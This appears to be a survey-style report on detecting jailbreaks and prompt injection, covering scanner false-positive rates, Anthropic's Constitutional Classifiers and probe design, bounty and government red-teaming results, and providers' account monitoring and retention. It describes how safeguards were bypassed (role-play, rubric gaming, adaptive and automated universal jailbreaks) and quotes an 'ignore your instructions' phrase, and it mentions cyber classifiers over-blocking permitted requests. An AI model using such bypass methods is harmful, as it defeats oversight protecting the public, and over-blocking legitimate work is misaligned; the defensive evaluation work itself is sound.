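| Harmless prompts flagged | 999 | 5,994 | 130,869 |
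| Share of flags that are real attempts | 35% | 13% | 0.7% |
| Hours of review | 25 | 115 | 2,197 |
| Review time per attempt found | 3 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |

One minute is a realistic time to review a short prompt. The students who labelled difficult prompts for Ferrao and colleagues took a median of 57 seconds. A long conversation would take longer, but a reviewer could dismiss an algebra question in a few seconds.

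Reading Platform 3's flags at one minute each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. If the million prompts arrived in a single day, the operator would need about 275 people working eight-hour shifts. The extra reading would find only about 16 more attempts than reading Platform 2's flags, or one for roughly every 130 extra hours. In practice, an operator would more likely let the filter block prompts automatically and have people read a sample instead. Reading a random sample of 500 of Platform 3's flags would take a little over eight hours and should turn up three or four attempts.

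Platform 1 would need much less review, partly because 472 of the 1,000 attempts would never reach a reviewer.

The results depend heavily on how common attempts are. If one prompt in 100 were an attempt, real attempts would make up about 84%, 61% and 7% of the three platforms' flags. Small errors in the false positive rate also change the results substantially. Platform 1's rate is based on a single harmless prompt that was wrongly flagged, so its true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Real attempts could then make up anywhere from about 95% down to 9% of its flags. Measuring a rate this low takes tens of thousands of harmless prompts.

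The harmless prompts must also resemble the service's own traffic. Few customer-service assistants receive 250 maths problems in every 1,000 prompts, so Platform 3's workload there might be much smaller than the table suggests. If the four datasets were equal in size and the service received no maths, Platform 3's false positive rate would be 4.8%, which is still about 48,000 false alarms per million prompts.

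### Other tests on jailbreaks

The false positive rates reported in later tests are all lower than Platform 3's, though the harmless prompts were different. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares a new detector with several established ones. With the chat model ChatGLM3-6B, the new detector caught 93.1% of jailbreaks from the prompt alone. It caught 93.9% when it could also check the model's output, compared with 72.0% for the best of the others. On harmless prompts, the false positive rates were 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for the new detector and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter.

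The new detector therefore caught more attacks than Llama Guard 4 and PromptGuard but raised more false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a false positive rate of 1.6% produces about 16,000 false alarms per million prompts, compared with about 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. A busy service might reasonably accept more missed attacks to get fewer false alarms if its chat model already refused most jailbreaks. The new detector's developers ran the comparison, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

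The detection rate can also depend on what counts as an attack. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes a detector that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output, but only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, because its designers did not intend it to catch unsuccessful ones. The higher rate is relevant to an operator who mainly wants to prevent harmful answers, and the lower rate to one who wants to know who is probing the system. Two scanners' detection rates can be compared only if both refer to the same kind of attack.

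All of Palo Alto Networks' jailbreaks were single messages. Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge could recognise jailbreaks in conversations, which averaged about three attacking prompts. In a red-teaming challenge, 48 master's students in Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva, a language model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers excluded successful attacks on the system's instructions because it was debatable whether those showed malicious intent. This left 91 conversations.

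GPT-5 read only the user's side of each conversation and classified whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 60 of the 91 conversations that contained an attempt (65.9%). When the researchers added their classification of jailbreak techniques to its instructions, it detected 71 (78.0%), including 13 it had previously missed, but it missed two it had previously detected.

The test contained no harmless conversations, so GPT-5's false alarm rate is unknown, and a judge that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The longer instructions may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak. Repeating the experiment after adding ordinary conversations, some of them long pieces of fiction, would show whether the classification helped GPT-5 distinguish them from jailbreaks.

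### Tests on prompt injection

Other tests cover prompt injection, and their results can't be averaged with those for jailbreaks, because a scanner built to detect phrases like "ignore your instructions" may not flag a jailbreak written as a villain's monologue.

Gakh and Bahsi tested three open-source tools on 12,000 prompts in June 2025. Of these, 11,000 were attacks that tried to make a document-reading assistant reveal its hidden instructions, and 1,000 were ordinary requests to the same assistant. The attacks were divided into 11 classes of 1,000, each using one of five techniques or a combination of them. The researchers kept only attacks that had worked on the assistant.

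| | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0.0% |

Gakh and Bahsi recommend Vigil where false positives must be as rare as possible and Rebuff for average needs. But Rebuff's figures depend on the researchers' own repairs to the tool. One repair was to its canary word, a secret string that Rebuff adds to the hidden instructions. If the string appears in the assistant's answer, the instructions have probably leaked. As supplied, this check caught at most 1% of any class of attack. After the researchers added a line telling the assistant how to treat the string, it caught between 41% and 94%, depending on the class. The standard version of Rebuff is therefore likely to perform worse than the repaired one. Results also depend heavily on the LLM judge. With GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4o, Rebuff's judge alone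 flagged about half of the harmless prompts.

Vigil raised no false alarms in 1,000 harmless prompts, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. The researchers also tuned some of Vigil's and Rebuff's thresholds on the test prompts, which probably makes both tools look slightly better than they are.

A high proportion of attacks in a test set can make a poor scanner look excellent. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. Because 11 in 12 prompts in this set were attacks, a scanner that flagged everything would have had a precision of 91.7% and an F1 of 95.6%. Gakh and Bahsi noticed this and chose their thresholds with a measure that gives much more weight to precision. LLM Guard's precision in the test was 98.9%, but with the same error rates and one attack per 1,000 prompts, it would be about 0.8%.

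Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, examined how far a scanner's results carry over from one test set to another. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts, a mixture of plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless requests. They then tested them on 149 held-back prompts from the same sources and on three outside sets:

- The first has 384 plain harmful requests and 384 ordinary instructions.
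- The second pairs 339 prompt injections with 339 harmless prompts from NotInject, a collection written to contain words that often appear in attacks.
- The third, from the company Qualifire, has 1,993 prompt injections and 1,993 harmless prompts.

They also tested the Protect AI classifier that LLM Guard uses, without retraining it. For a fair comparison, they looked at how many attacks each detector caught when its threshold let it flag 5% of the harmless prompts in each set:

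| Test set | Word-frequency model | DeBERTa, a small neural network | LLM Guard's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training prompts | 62% | 94% | 27% |
| Plain harmful requests | 28% | 52% | 21% |
| Injections and NotInject | 54% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Qualifire | 15% | 29% | 33% |

DeBERTa's detection rate fell from 94% on familiar material to 29% on the Qualifire set. LLM Guard's classifier was the best of the three on Qualifire but caught almost nothing in the NotInject test, where it scored many harmless prompts higher than the attacks. Its 21% detection rate on plain harmful requests is less of a failure, since these contain no injection to detect.

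In Gakh and Bahsi's test of Vigil, the same classifier caught 98.6% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, so its detection rate ranged from 0.3% to 98.6% depending on the test. A supplier could truthfully quote only the higher figure, but that would badly mislead a customer whose users often write innocent prompts containing suspicious words.

The numbers are less exact than they look. The test on familiar material had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% false positive rate meant wrongly flagging two of them. DeBERTa's 60% on the NotInject test is an average over three versions trained on different random selections of the same material, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Akinrele and Gowda also chose these thresholds using the test sets themselves. An operator has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives and may end up with a quite different false positive rate.

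The performance of simple methods varies just as much. Munirathinam tested the written patterns in his own tool, prompt-shield, on three outside benchmarks containing 8,276 prompt injections. He added this test in July 2026 to a paper first posted in April. He had not used any of the benchmarks to design the patterns, and he switched off the tool's other detectors. The patterns caught 5,218 injections (63.0%), with rates of 55.2%, 64.0% and 85.2% on the three benchmarks. The lowest rate came from the largest benchmark, which supplied almost three-quarters of the attacks and so pulled the overall rate down.

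Much of the variation depends on the kind of attack. On average, the patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions and about 99% of attempts to steal data, which often contain a recognisable web address or account number. They caught only about 37% of subtler injections that resembled ordinary requests. Munirathinam describes a 35% to 45% ceiling for these subtler attacks, but individual results ranged from 11.7% to 75.4%, so some were well above it.

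On other collections, the same patterns caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in one that consisted mostly of direct orders to ignore instructions, but only one of 60 in another that consisted mostly of paraphrases. The false positive rate was 0.9% on NotInject (three of 339 prompts) but 31.8% on the harmless tasks in a collection for AI agents, where ordinary administrative requests use many of the same words as attacks. The patterns flagged none of the eight clean prompts in one of the outside benchmarks, but eight prompts are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

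Munirathinam also reports a failure of one of his own detectors, which shows why outside tests matter. The detector looks for a sudden change of writing style inside a document, which may mean that an attacker has inserted text. With the detector switched on, the tool made no mistakes on a test set he had built knowing what the detector measured. He later tried it on 50 new documents, 30 of which contained injections in the same style as the surrounding text. The detector found none of them by itself, but the tool found 22 when it combined the detector with the patterns and another detector.

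### Harmless role-play and reverse psychology

None of these tests has a separate false positive rate for harmless role-play, and no other published test seems to have one. This is a serious gap for any service whose users write fiction, practise interviews or talk to characters. Palo Alto Networks' examples of harmless prompts include a request for a poem about the sun, but no personas. The NotInject prompts test whether a scanner flags harmless prompts because they contain suspicious words, but a scanner could pass that test and still treat every invented character as an attack.

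The nearest evidence concerns harmless questions that sound harmful. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) warns that aggressively tuned jailbreak detectors flag such questions too often. Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. The Harry Potter question suggests that fiction can cause false alarms, but it contains no role-play, and the warning doesn't include a false-alarm rate for fiction.

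A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher one for fiction. Suppose a third of a service's million prompts involve fiction, close to the share of conversations with a fiction request in one large collection of ChatGPT exchanges. A scanner that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 2% of fiction would raise about 670 false alarms on ordinary prompts and 6,700 on fiction. A test without fiction would give a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the service's actual rate would be more than seven times as high.

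To measure this properly, testers would need several thousand real role-play prompts that people had read and judged harmless. These should include villains, crimes and characters with unpleasant opinions, because prompts with only friendly characters are too easy to classify. A matching set of role-play jailbreaks would then show whether the scanner can tell the two apart. The jailbreaks should vary in wording, because a test with only one style would give a misleading result for role-play as a whole. Akinrele and Gowda built a set of written rules that scores prompts for signs of attack. In their published examples, an order to become a character without restrictions scores 4.8, but a role-play request for help with a phishing scam scores 0.9 because its wording matches none of the rules for role changes.

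No test seems to score reverse psychology as a separate class, so even its detection rate is missing. The classification by Giarrusso and colleagues includes emotional and coercive persuasion but not reverse psychology. In the Palo Alto Networks test, the three platforms missed seven, one and two indirect requests, which hint at something harmful without stating it. Some of these might have been reverse psychology, but the category is broader, and the total number of indirect requests in the set is unknown.

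Testers can't rely on a language model to sort old test sets. When Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in their 91 conversations, it found on average only 22% of the broad families that human annotators had marked. It found 26% when its instructions included the classification. People would have to label the prompts, after first agreeing on a definition of reverse psychology.

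A useful test would include the earlier messages in each conversation and pair each jailbreak attempt with a sincere request in nearly the same words, such as a homeowner's question about which mistakes make a burglar alarm useless. The set would have to be fairly large, because a measured detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way with 50 attempts, and about three with 1,000.

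## Scanning the whole exchange, tested by paid attackers

Fixed tests tend to make a scanner look stronger than it is, because the attacks in them never change. A real attacker can see that a prompt failed, reword it and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates near zero.

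A harder test is to pay people to break the system. Anthropic has done this repeatedly with its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has published how many attempts people made, how many succeeded and how often the classifiers flagged live traffic.

### The first generation

Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic had a language model write example prompts and answers for each category, then translated, reworded and disguised them to add variety. Anthropic used the examples to train one classifier that read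 the user's prompt and another that read the model's answer as it was generated and could stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months they spent roughly 4,700 hours on it, though this estimate is partly self-reported and the true figure could be nearer 3,200. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards.

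The prototype was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. No single technique in the test worked on all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

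The results of a public trial in February 2025 were less reassuring. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants got all eight answers in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak, one had found a borderline case, and the other two had used methods too narrow to count. Role-play was among the most successful approaches.

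The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They received automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have responded to the first successful attacks.

Government testers found more weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which tested several versions of the system before and after release. They had access that the bounty hunters lacked, including unguarded models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. One of their universal jailbreaks led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of patching the flaw.

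### Reading the prompt and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described the redesigned system. The older design had a gap because its two classifiers worked separately. A prompt can look harmless until the model starts to answer it, and an answer can look harmless without the prompt. For example, "The second one" tells you nothing by itself, but it gives away the ending of a murder mystery if the prompt asked which of three suspects was the killer.

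Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens together with everything before it and can stop the answer at any point.

Scanning the whole exchange should help with the requests that are hardest for a prompt scanner. When a novelist asks for a burglar's boastful speech, an exchange classifier that covered burglary could let the speech through unless it turned into working instructions. When a user hides a request behind reverse psychology, the prompt may contain nothing suspicious, but the answer would still contain the instructions. The classifier would treat a sincere homeowner who got the same answer no differently, because it judges what the model reveals and cannot check why the user wants it. These expectations are based on the design, as Cunningham and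 colleagues did not report separate results for role-play or reverse psychology.

Disguising an exchange well enough to fool a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who got past the classifiers might therefore receive bad advice. But one attack lowered accuracy much less than the other, which suggests that somebody could find a third that lowers it even less.

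The first exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair because a fairly large model had to read every answer as well as every prompt.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce the computing required, Anthropic arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one scans every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. Frequent false alarms at the first stage are acceptable because it never refuses anything. Each one takes some extra computing, but the user normally notices nothing.

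In this version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 43% of the compute needed to read everything with the large classifier, 33% for the first stage and 10% for the second. The cascade, more efficient software and newer models together cut the compute used by the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

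The second stage of a cascade checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so an attacker only has to get past the small first-stage classifier. Anthropic therefore set that classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier red-teaming.

### The probe

The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost. In the final system, Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, which needs no separate language model. The probe uses the numbers that Claude already computes for each token as it reads the prompt and writes the answer. It multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

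p = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of internal numbers at token t, taken from all the model's layers. W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The total inside the brackets is z, and σ is the same conversion that small trained classifiers use. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

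One token can produce a high score by accident, so during training the probe uses the average of z over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose Claude is writing about poisons in detective novels. Fifteen tokens have a z of −3, and one, the name of a poison, has a z of 5. That token alone would score 0.99, but the average z across all 16 is −2.5, which gives a score of 0.08, so the answer continues. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens. This works in much the same way, but the system stores only one number instead of the last 16.

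Training the probe raised another problem. Each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to make a judgement at every token. A harmful answer may open with a perfectly harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that paragraph as harmless. Anthropic therefore gave each position in an exchange a weight:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ / τ)

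The denominator sums over all positions, and τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting is tilted towards high scores. In an exchange with two positions, whose z̄ values are −2 and 3, the first would get 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the harmless opening low with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which matters because one flag is enough to cut off an answer.

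When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second-stage classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final decision combines the two z values:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which corresponds to a score of 0.44. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the result is 1.1 + 0.45 = 1.55, which corresponds to a score of 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5 (Anthropic's actual threshold isn't public), the system would allow the first exchange and stop the second. A strongly negative value from either one can thus outweigh a mildly positive value from the other.

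Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming to check whether the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. The probe's scores matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than another external classifier's did, and the two together stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best mix of the two on the same exchanges they used to measure it, which slightly overstates how well the combination works, but an equal mix did almost as well. The probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything alone.

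Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can influence what a model writes more easily than its internal numbers. This is plausible, but it probably depends on which tokens the probe reads. In the role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues, the signal that a request was harmful stayed strong at the request but nearly vanished at the start of the answer. A probe that reads every token is less exposed to this fading than one that reads only the last token before the answer.

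### What the paid attackers found

Anthropic tested four systems with people recruited through its bounty programme, again with operational support from HackerOne. Participants had to find one strategy that worked on eight questions about weapons. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum of between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

A language model graded the attackers' answers. For each question, it wrote a rubric listing the key information in answers from a model without safeguards, then checked how many of those items an attacker's answer included. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. An attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

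| | Older design | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Final system with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Running cost relative to the older design | 100% | 150% | 28% | 3.5% |

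Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made nearly two attempts a minute, so an "attempt" is a single query, often a small variation on the one before. Anthropic counted queries only from people whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time, because some participants may have been using the free access for other work.

The final system has the lowest measured rate of vulnerabilities, but the difference could easily be luck. At the older design's rate, participants would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. If both systems were equally hard to break, a gap at least this large in the final system's favour would appear about 15% of the time. With only one discovery, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 28 per million attempts, a range that includes the measured rates of all three other systems.

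The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat stronger. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, and chance alone would produce such a gap only about one time in 20. This calculation treats each attempt as independent, but one skilled person may send thousands of related queries, so the real uncertainty is greater.

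Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the one attack on the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery for any other system. This is weak evidence, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually come sooner than a single discovery, even when all are equally difficult.

The rounds also differed in other ways. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, and gave participants practice questions with their rubrics. The practice questions may have helped attackers, and the lower payments may have discouraged them from reporting partial successes. The rounds also used different versions of Claude, although Anthropic argues that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them.

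### What the rubric counted

With so few discoveries, a single grading decision can change the result. If a human expert decided that the one successful attack on the final system had produced useless answers, the system's discovery rate would drop to zero.

In the bounty on the prototype, Sharma and colleagues had already found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading rubric instead of defeating the classifiers. Some participants asked a milder version of the forbidden question, and others obtained very long answers that matched rubric items without giving much practical help. Both tactics made the defences look weaker than they were. In the public trial, the grader also refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

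One apparent universal jailbreak in the prototype bounty came from a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifiers had correctly flagged the answers. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed this error, which is a good reason to test the complete service against attackers.

The headline numbers leave out narrower successes, so an attack that answered five of the eight questions doesn't appear in the table. In the prototype bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question with at least half the unguarded model's detail, although none answered all ten. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because someone without training would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. That focus is reasonable for weapons, but a company worried about a single leaked document or one dangerous answer to a child would need to count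 narrower successes too.

### Flags on live traffic

A bounty can't show how often a scanner interferes with ordinary users. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored the traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

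At those rates, about 55,000 of every million queries would go to the second stage and 500 would be flagged. A person spending one minute on each flag could read them all in a little over eight hours, though long scientific conversations would take longer.

Nobody has published how many of the flags were mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.05% counts every query the system would have refused, including any real attempts to get help with weapons, though Anthropic's summary presents it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The false positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%. That is much lower than the rates for the commercial filters in the Unit 42 test, but those filters covered many kinds of harm, and a scanner that looks only for weapons has far fewer chances to be wrong. The flags also don't show how many real attempts the system missed.

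Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation, which it says raised refusals by 0.38%. The paper's comparison of the four systems gives the older design a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The two figures measure different things:

- The 0.38% comes from the chemical-weapons version of early 2025. It is the increase in refusals, in percentage points, on a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the increase wasn't statistically significant.
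- The 0.073% is the share of live queries that a later version of the older design refused in its first week of use. Anthropic had rebuilt this version for the 2026 comparison.

Comparing 0.05% with the second figure is fairer and gives a drop of about a third. On the same measure, the first exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and the two-stage cascade refused 0.036%, so the final system refused slightly more than either.

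The saving in computing is much clearer. The classifiers of early 2025 added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% for Claude Opus 4, which makes it practical to scan every exchange.

### Attackers outside the bounty

Anthropic built the classifiers, chose the questions, wrote the grading rules and published the results. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but outside researchers can't repeat the main experiments without access to the system.

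The best reason not to read too much into the zeros in the table is in a footnote, where Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had made 569,000 attempts on the same system without finding one, so the number of attempts is a poor substitute for the skill of the people making them. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US government institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for testing various versions, but give no counts from those tests.

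UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an independent test from February 2026, in which an automated attack produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met the standard of its bounty programme. The announcement doesn't identify the version tested, so it doesn't show whether the final system with the probe would have resisted the attack.

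The attack was also far too difficult for most people. UK AISI took months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, but an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, since a defence that judges each exchange separately can't detect repeated attempts by the same person.

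A system that covers only weapons also leaves most other misuse to the model's own refusals and to other safeguards. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that UK AISI, where he works, had broken the safeguards of every leading model it tested. Attacks took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. The time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which Davies attributes to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. A low rate of successful attacks on weapons questions therefore doesn't imply a low rate for fraud, harassment or attempts to extract a customer-service assistant's private instructions.

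### Classifiers for cyber misuse

Anthropic has since applied classifiers to cybersecurity requests, with a different balance between missed attacks and false alarms. The classifiers on its Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, sort these requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing a known flaw. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin than for earlier models, so the classifiers block some requests it would prefer to allow. These may include requests to scan a publicly accessible system. Many users complained to Anthropic that the safeguards were too broad.

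Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in this field. It scores four things: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The total sets a minimum level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Narrow jailbreaks can still receive a high level if their results are dangerous enough, whereas the weapons bounties mostly left them out of the headline count.

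One such case arose soon after Fable 5's launch. Government, private and internal teams had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then reported a narrower bypass. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the bypass got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code to exploit one. Anthropic maintained that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, but it trained a new classifier to block the technique. It also now sends requests that Fable 5 blocks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

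## What deployed systems and incidents show

The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers for a bounty risked only their time. On a live service, a flag can lead to someone losing their account or to a call to the police, and the person who decides may have little evidence beyond the text.

Evidence about these decisions comes mainly from companies' policies, a few published totals and reports of single incidents. An incident report can prove that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, because nobody counts unnoticed attacks or false alarms.

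### From a flag to a ban

Microsoft says that classifiers check each prompt and answer on the OpenAI models that businesses rent through its Azure cloud, and that filters can block harmful content immediately. A second system scores patterns in a customer's use over time, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Microsoft gives repeated jailbreak attempts as an example of conduct likely to raise the score.

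Flagged prompts and answers may then go to review, which is done by default by software, including language models. A Microsoft employee may take over if the software is unavailable or isn't confident enough about a complicated case, and confirms or corrects the flag under written guidelines. People therefore see mostly the cases in which the software had low confidence, which are probably also the ones on which human graders disagree most.

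If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend customers for severe or repeated abuse. The customer is typically a business whose users wrote the prompts. For example, if pupils keep testing the limits of a tutoring service, Microsoft writes to the tutoring company, which has to find out who did it and why.

According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules. For businesses that connect their own software to its models, it bases warnings on how much violating behaviour occurs across the whole account. It may ban an account for repeated violations or for reasons unrelated to any prompt, such as signing up from an unsupported country. A banned user can still log in to appeal, delete the account or export its data, though Anthropic restricts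 some exports depending on the violation.

OpenAI has a separate review process for ChatGPT users who seem to be planning to hurt others. A small team trained on its usage policies reads their conversations and can ban the users. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. When it described this process, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

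### Who may read a prompt, and for how long

Reviewers can only read what the company has kept. For business customers using its API, OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Microsoft's document on who may read flagged Azure prompts gives no storage period. In February 2025, a Microsoft employee told a customer that the limit was 30 days (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

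Anthropic keeps the text of flagged consumer chats for up to two years and its classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my data?* Only designated members of its trust and safety team may read consumer chats to enforce the rules, and only on a need-to-know basis.

| Service | How long the company keeps prompts | Who may read flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models used through a business's own software | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Human reviewers, unless the customer has an exemption |
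| Microsoft Azure | Up to 30 days, according to Singh | Authorised employees, after a manager approves the request |
| Anthropic's consumer apps | Up to two years if flagged | Designated trust and safety staff |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for businesses that previously had nothing stored | 30 days, longer if flagged | A small set of approved reviewers, with every access logged |

Anthropic can keep a score for up to seven years, five years longer than the conversation itself. Once the conversation is deleted, nobody can reread it to check whether a high score came from a real jailbreak attempt or from fiction such as a thriller.

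Hospitals, law firms and other businesses with confidential material often want the provider to store nothing. Microsoft lets eligible customers apply to turn off storage and human review. Software may still check their prompts, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate. If the software finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access and ask them to accept human review.

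OpenAI offers similar exemptions but reserves the right to withdraw them for particular models. In one version, OpenAI keeps the prompts in encrypted logs that people can't read unless the law requires it. Another version, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image that a customer submits, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check, regardless of any exemption.

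Anthropic made storage compulsory for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Its *Covered Models* lists two, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A business that insists on having nothing stored can use neither, but it can continue to use older models under its existing agreement. Every business that wants the new models must give up some privacy, including the great majority that presumably do not intend to misuse them.

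### Watching the account as well as the prompt

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the retention rule by arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations on the same prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose the attacker sends 300 from one account, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past a scanner. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the scanner would also flag about 297 of them, so a system that counted flags by account could stop the attacker after the first dozen.

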